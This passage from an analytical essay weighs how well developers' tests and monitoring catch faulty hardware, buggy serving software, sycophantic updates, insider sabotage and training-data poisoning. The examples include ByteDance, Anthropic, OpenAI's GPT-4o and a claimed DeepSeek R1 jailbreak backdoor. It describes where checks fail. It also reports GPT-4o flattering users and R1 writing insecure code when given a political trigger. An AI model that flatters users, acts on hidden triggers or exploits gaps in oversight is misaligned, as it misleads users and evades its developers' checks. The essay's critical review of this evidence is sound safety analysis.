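Their detector checks the arithmetic instead of the model's performance. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later in the same step. On healthy hardware the two calculations match bit for bit, so the detector compares short fingerprints of them. It also adds checksums to some of the large matrix multiplications and repeats any that look suspicious. These checks slowed training by 0.86%. To look for missed faults, the team periodically repeated whole training tasks and investigated unexplained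 crashes. They found one more faulty GPU, whose errors occurred in a part of the model that the detector did not cover, and they accept that there may have been others.

### How much the loss curve caught

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a second group at ByteDance, measured how well ordinary monitoring finds faulty hardware. It compared several methods using records from production training. The table gives the share of confirmed faulty GPUs that each method found.

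| Method | Faulty GPUs found |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of error logs | 17.5% |
| A standard stress test | 20% |
| Loss and gradient norm | 25% |
| Hardware diagnostic tools | 30% |
| Stress tests with inputs chosen to provoke errors | 37.5% |
| Limits on the optimizer's running statistics | 50% |
| Exact replay of the training that raised the alarm | 100% |

The last figure is weaker evidence than it seems because replays also helped confirm which GPUs were faulty. The table would omit any faulty GPU that every method missed, so the loss and gradient norm could catch less than 25% of faulty GPUs.

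Zheng and colleagues also injected faults. The loss alone revealed 16% of them, after an average of 127 training steps, while replay revealed 91%, after an average of three. During a 127-step delay, the developer may save a corrupted checkpoint. With a checkpoint every 250 steps, as in the K2-Horizon runs, this would happen up to about half the time.

In one case, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss spiked dramatically in the first two runs, but the engineers suspected a hardware fault only after the third and fourth went smoothly. Four of the later runs also spiked, at different steps from the earlier ones, whereas a bug in the code would normally strike at the same step each time. The engineers stopped training, took the suspect machines offline, and confirmed that a GPU was defective.

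According to Zheng and colleagues, engineers who see such anomalies usually suspect the software first and can lose days or weeks looking for a bug that isn't there. They tend to consider hardware only after ruling out everything else, and would presumably consider sabotage even later. So Banerjee's worry that developers might have evidence of an attack without looking for one seems reasonable.

### How companies search for faulty hardware

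For the first Gemini models, Google repeated calculations exactly to find wrong results, scanned idle machines for faults, and kept spare machines ready to take over. Finding a faulty machine on earlier large runs could still take many hours. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a system that immediately repeats any training step with suspicious measurements and compares checksums from each chip. This system usually identifies a faulty chip within minutes.

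During the Gemini 2.5 run, Google repeated about 0.25% of steps because their measurements looked suspicious. Only 6% of those repeats, or about 15 of every 100,000 steps in the run, turned out to involve real hardware corruption, so a suspicious measurement alone was weak evidence of corruption. The system would also miss a fault that left all the monitored measurements looking normal.

Regular hardware tests help but leave long gaps. Meta (2025) tests its machines during maintenance and covers the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, so a chip that went bad just after its test could corrupt training for weeks. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) estimates, partly from Google's data centers, that about one chip in a thousand passes the manufacturer's tests and later causes silent corruption. At ByteDance, 40% of the cases appeared about a year after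 the GPU went into service.

Faulty chips also pass tests because they fail irregularly. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on a GPU known to be faulty, and the loss was abnormal in only one run. The manufacturer's diagnostics, which take hours, identified two of eight faulty machines.

These methods would not reveal an edit to a stored checkpoint, because they compare one machine's calculations with another's or with a repeat on the same machine. If every machine has loaded the same altered weights and calculates correctly, the results will agree. A developer who repeats steps whenever the loss looks odd is therefore well protected against bad chips but still needs a hash or an older checkpoint to detect tampering with the file.

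### Three bugs that Anthropic's tests missed

Routine tests of a deployed model have to find problems amid a huge number of ordinary requests. In August and September 2025, three separate bugs lowered the quality of answers from Anthropic's Claude models. The bugs were in the software that runs the models, and nobody had tampered with the weights, but they still show how sensitive a leading developer's tests were to a real decline.

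The first bug began on August 5 and sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial summary of Anthropic's account. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests then made the problem much worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

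The other two bugs began in late August. One was a configuration error that occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The other came from a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. This bug sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the behavior could change when engineers turned on debugging tools.

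User complaints revealed the problem. Anthropic opened an investigation in early September, about four weeks after the first bug appeared. In its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), it thanked users whose detailed reports had helped it isolate the bugs. Anthropic admitted that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting" (quoted in Willison, 2025). One reason, according to Anthropic, was that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

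The share of requests affected probably also mattered. If each misrouted request was 10 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer, the average score would fall by 0.08 points with 0.8% of requests affected, and by 1.6 points at the 16% peak. A paired test on 1,000 questions could easily miss either drop. If the tests ran on servers that the bug did not affect, they would have missed it however large its effect. Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users, and to develop tests that better distinguish working from broken software.

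A hash of the model file would have matched throughout the 2025 bugs. When users complained in April 2024 that Claude 3 had got worse, Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that "the model file never changes" and that every server loaded it from a pristine copy and ran the same software (quoted in Willison, 2024). The 2025 bugs did not contradict his claim about the file, but they showed that a model's answers can get much worse while the file stays intact.

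### Similar failures in 2026

Anthropic received more complaints in spring 2026, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three product changes, none of which altered the weights.

| Change | In effect | Result of earlier tests |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 to April 7 | Slightly lower scores, which Anthropic accepted in return for faster answers |
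| Bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Passed code reviews and several kinds of automated test |
| Instruction to write shorter answers | April 16 to 20 | No regressions in several weeks of testing |

Users noticed the decline before Anthropic could reproduce it. The company began investigating complaints in early March, but at first it could not easily distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its employees' own use of the product showed the problems. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause of the deleted reasoning, partly because two unrelated experiments hid the bug from its staff.

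The instruction to write shorter answers is the clearest example of a change that passed regression tests when it should have failed. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the model's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for two of its models, and the company immediately withdrew the instruction. The earlier tests may have missed the drop because they covered the wrong tasks, not because they had too few questions. Anthropic then decided to run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's instructions.

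### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's failure in April 2025 was closer to a targeted change, because this time the weights were different. The company had given GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, a new round of post-training. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them toward impulsive actions, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI had not intended this result.

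OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests before release. Scores on fixed sets of questions, including questions about the model's behavior, generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers thought that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the favorable numbers.

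The release began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, early use and complaints had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The tests had missed the problem, but it became obvious within days once very large numbers of people were using the model.

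GPT-4o's sycophancy was a broad tendency that did not need a rare trigger, like the political slant that Banerjee and Aarne expect testers to find easily. OpenAI had also discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time. But testers have to decide to look for such a tendency before they can ask about it. This is a reason not to rely on general benchmarks, but it is not an objection to the direct questioning that Banerjee and Aarne propose.

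The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that, together, the changes weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. A developer who tests each change separately could miss such an effect, whether or not the changes were made in good faith.

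### The sabotage case at ByteDance

The best-documented allegation of deliberate interference with model training is in a lawsuit by ByteDance. The company alleges that a doctoral intern, dissatisfied with how it allocated resources, tampered with the code of a model training project in June and July 2024. ByteDance dismissed the intern that August. TechNode reported in November that the company was seeking 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, plus expenses and a public apology. The intern has repeatedly denied involvement, and the Beijing court had not yet heard the case when TechNode reported it.

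ByteDance said that the interference affected a research project in its commercialization technology team, but not its official projects or other business. It called social media claims of much greater losses exaggerated. The damages it sought roughly indicate its own estimate of the losses. Legal experts cited by TechNode thought the sum was in line with direct losses such as wasted computing time.

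If the allegation is true, the interference went on for weeks before ByteDance acted. TechNode does not report how the company noticed, whether the loss looked abnormal or whether any regression test had passed, so the case reveals little about these tests. The case does support the general concern about insiders. Because the alleged tampering was in the training code, hashing the checkpoints would not have exposed it.

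### The DeepSeek R1 claim

As another example, Banerjee and Aarne write that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator "successfully backdoored" DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, by placing malicious text in public code repositories that the developer used for training. If this is correct, poisoning has already got past a major developer's tests.

The blog post *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) reports that R1 dropped its restrictions when a prompt referred to Pliny's work and asked it to behave accordingly, even without internet access. Pliny had published a collection of jailbreaks, prompts that get models to ignore their safety rules, for more than 25 models. Figueroa and Pliny conclude that R1 must have learned the behavior from that collection during training.

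The collection may explain why the prompt worked on R1, but the evidence is thin. The post gives no success rate and does not compare the prompt with a similar one that left out Pliny's name. If an invented name had worked equally well, the collection would not explain the result. R1 could also have learned about Pliny from other people's discussions of jailbreaks. The post includes no confirmation from DeepSeek that it trained R1 on the collection, and no comparison with a model trained without it.

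A model trained on many jailbreaks may be able to imitate them on request, much as it can imitate a style of poetry, without having a backdoor. Calling this behavior a planted trigger would require evidence that particular documents caused it. Banerjee and Aarne cite only the blog post, so their report adds no independent support.

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, the security company CrowdStrike reports that DeepSeek's R1 wrote a secure program when researchers asked it for a piece of code. When they added that the code was for a financial institution based in Tibet, R1 wrote a program with severe security flaws. An ordinary coding benchmark could easily miss this because it would be unlikely to mention Tibet.

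CrowdStrike's example does not show that anyone planted the behavior, which might be an accidental result of training the model to avoid certain political subjects. The comparison also depends on the code being reliably secure when the prompt doesn't mention Tibet. gersonkroiz ran what looks like a similar test, and a commenter on *gersonkroiz's Shortform* who read DeepSeek's answers to the unmodified prompts thought the model was writing insecure code all the time.

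### Gaps in the public record

These cases can't be used to work out how often tests detect tampering, because undetected attacks leave no public record. If developers had caught three attacks, the published cases would look the same whether there had been three attacks in total or 100. Lei and colleagues could partly address this problem for hardware faults because they had a second way to search for faults their detector missed. Developers have no comparable check for deliberate changes that someone is trying to hide.

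The record of accidents also underrepresents successful tests. When a regression test stops a bad update before release, users never see the problem, and the company has little reason to write about it. The Anthropic and OpenAI incidents became public because the tests had failed and many people had complained. They show that good tests can miss a noticeable decline, but not how often. Users are also much more likely to notice stray Thai characters or constant flattery than a backdoor whose trigger none of them will type.

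Companies decide how much to disclose. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 postmortem that it doesn't usually share that level of technical detail. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, discusses another mistake that outsiders could hardly have found. Anthropic had accidentally let training act on its models' written reasoning, which it had meant to leave alone. Redwood criticizes the company's processes but credits it with reporting the errors openly. Redwood also warns that such mistakes can make later safety tests misleading, because training may have shaped the behavior the tests rely on.

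None of these cases involves a state altering a leading developer's checkpoint. Banerjee and Aarne regard states as a major threat, but one person carried out the attack they give as an example of what has already happened. The lack of a known state case is only weak evidence that no state has tried. A state that succeeded would want to keep the altered model in use, and a developer that discovered the attack might have commercial or security reasons not to announce it.
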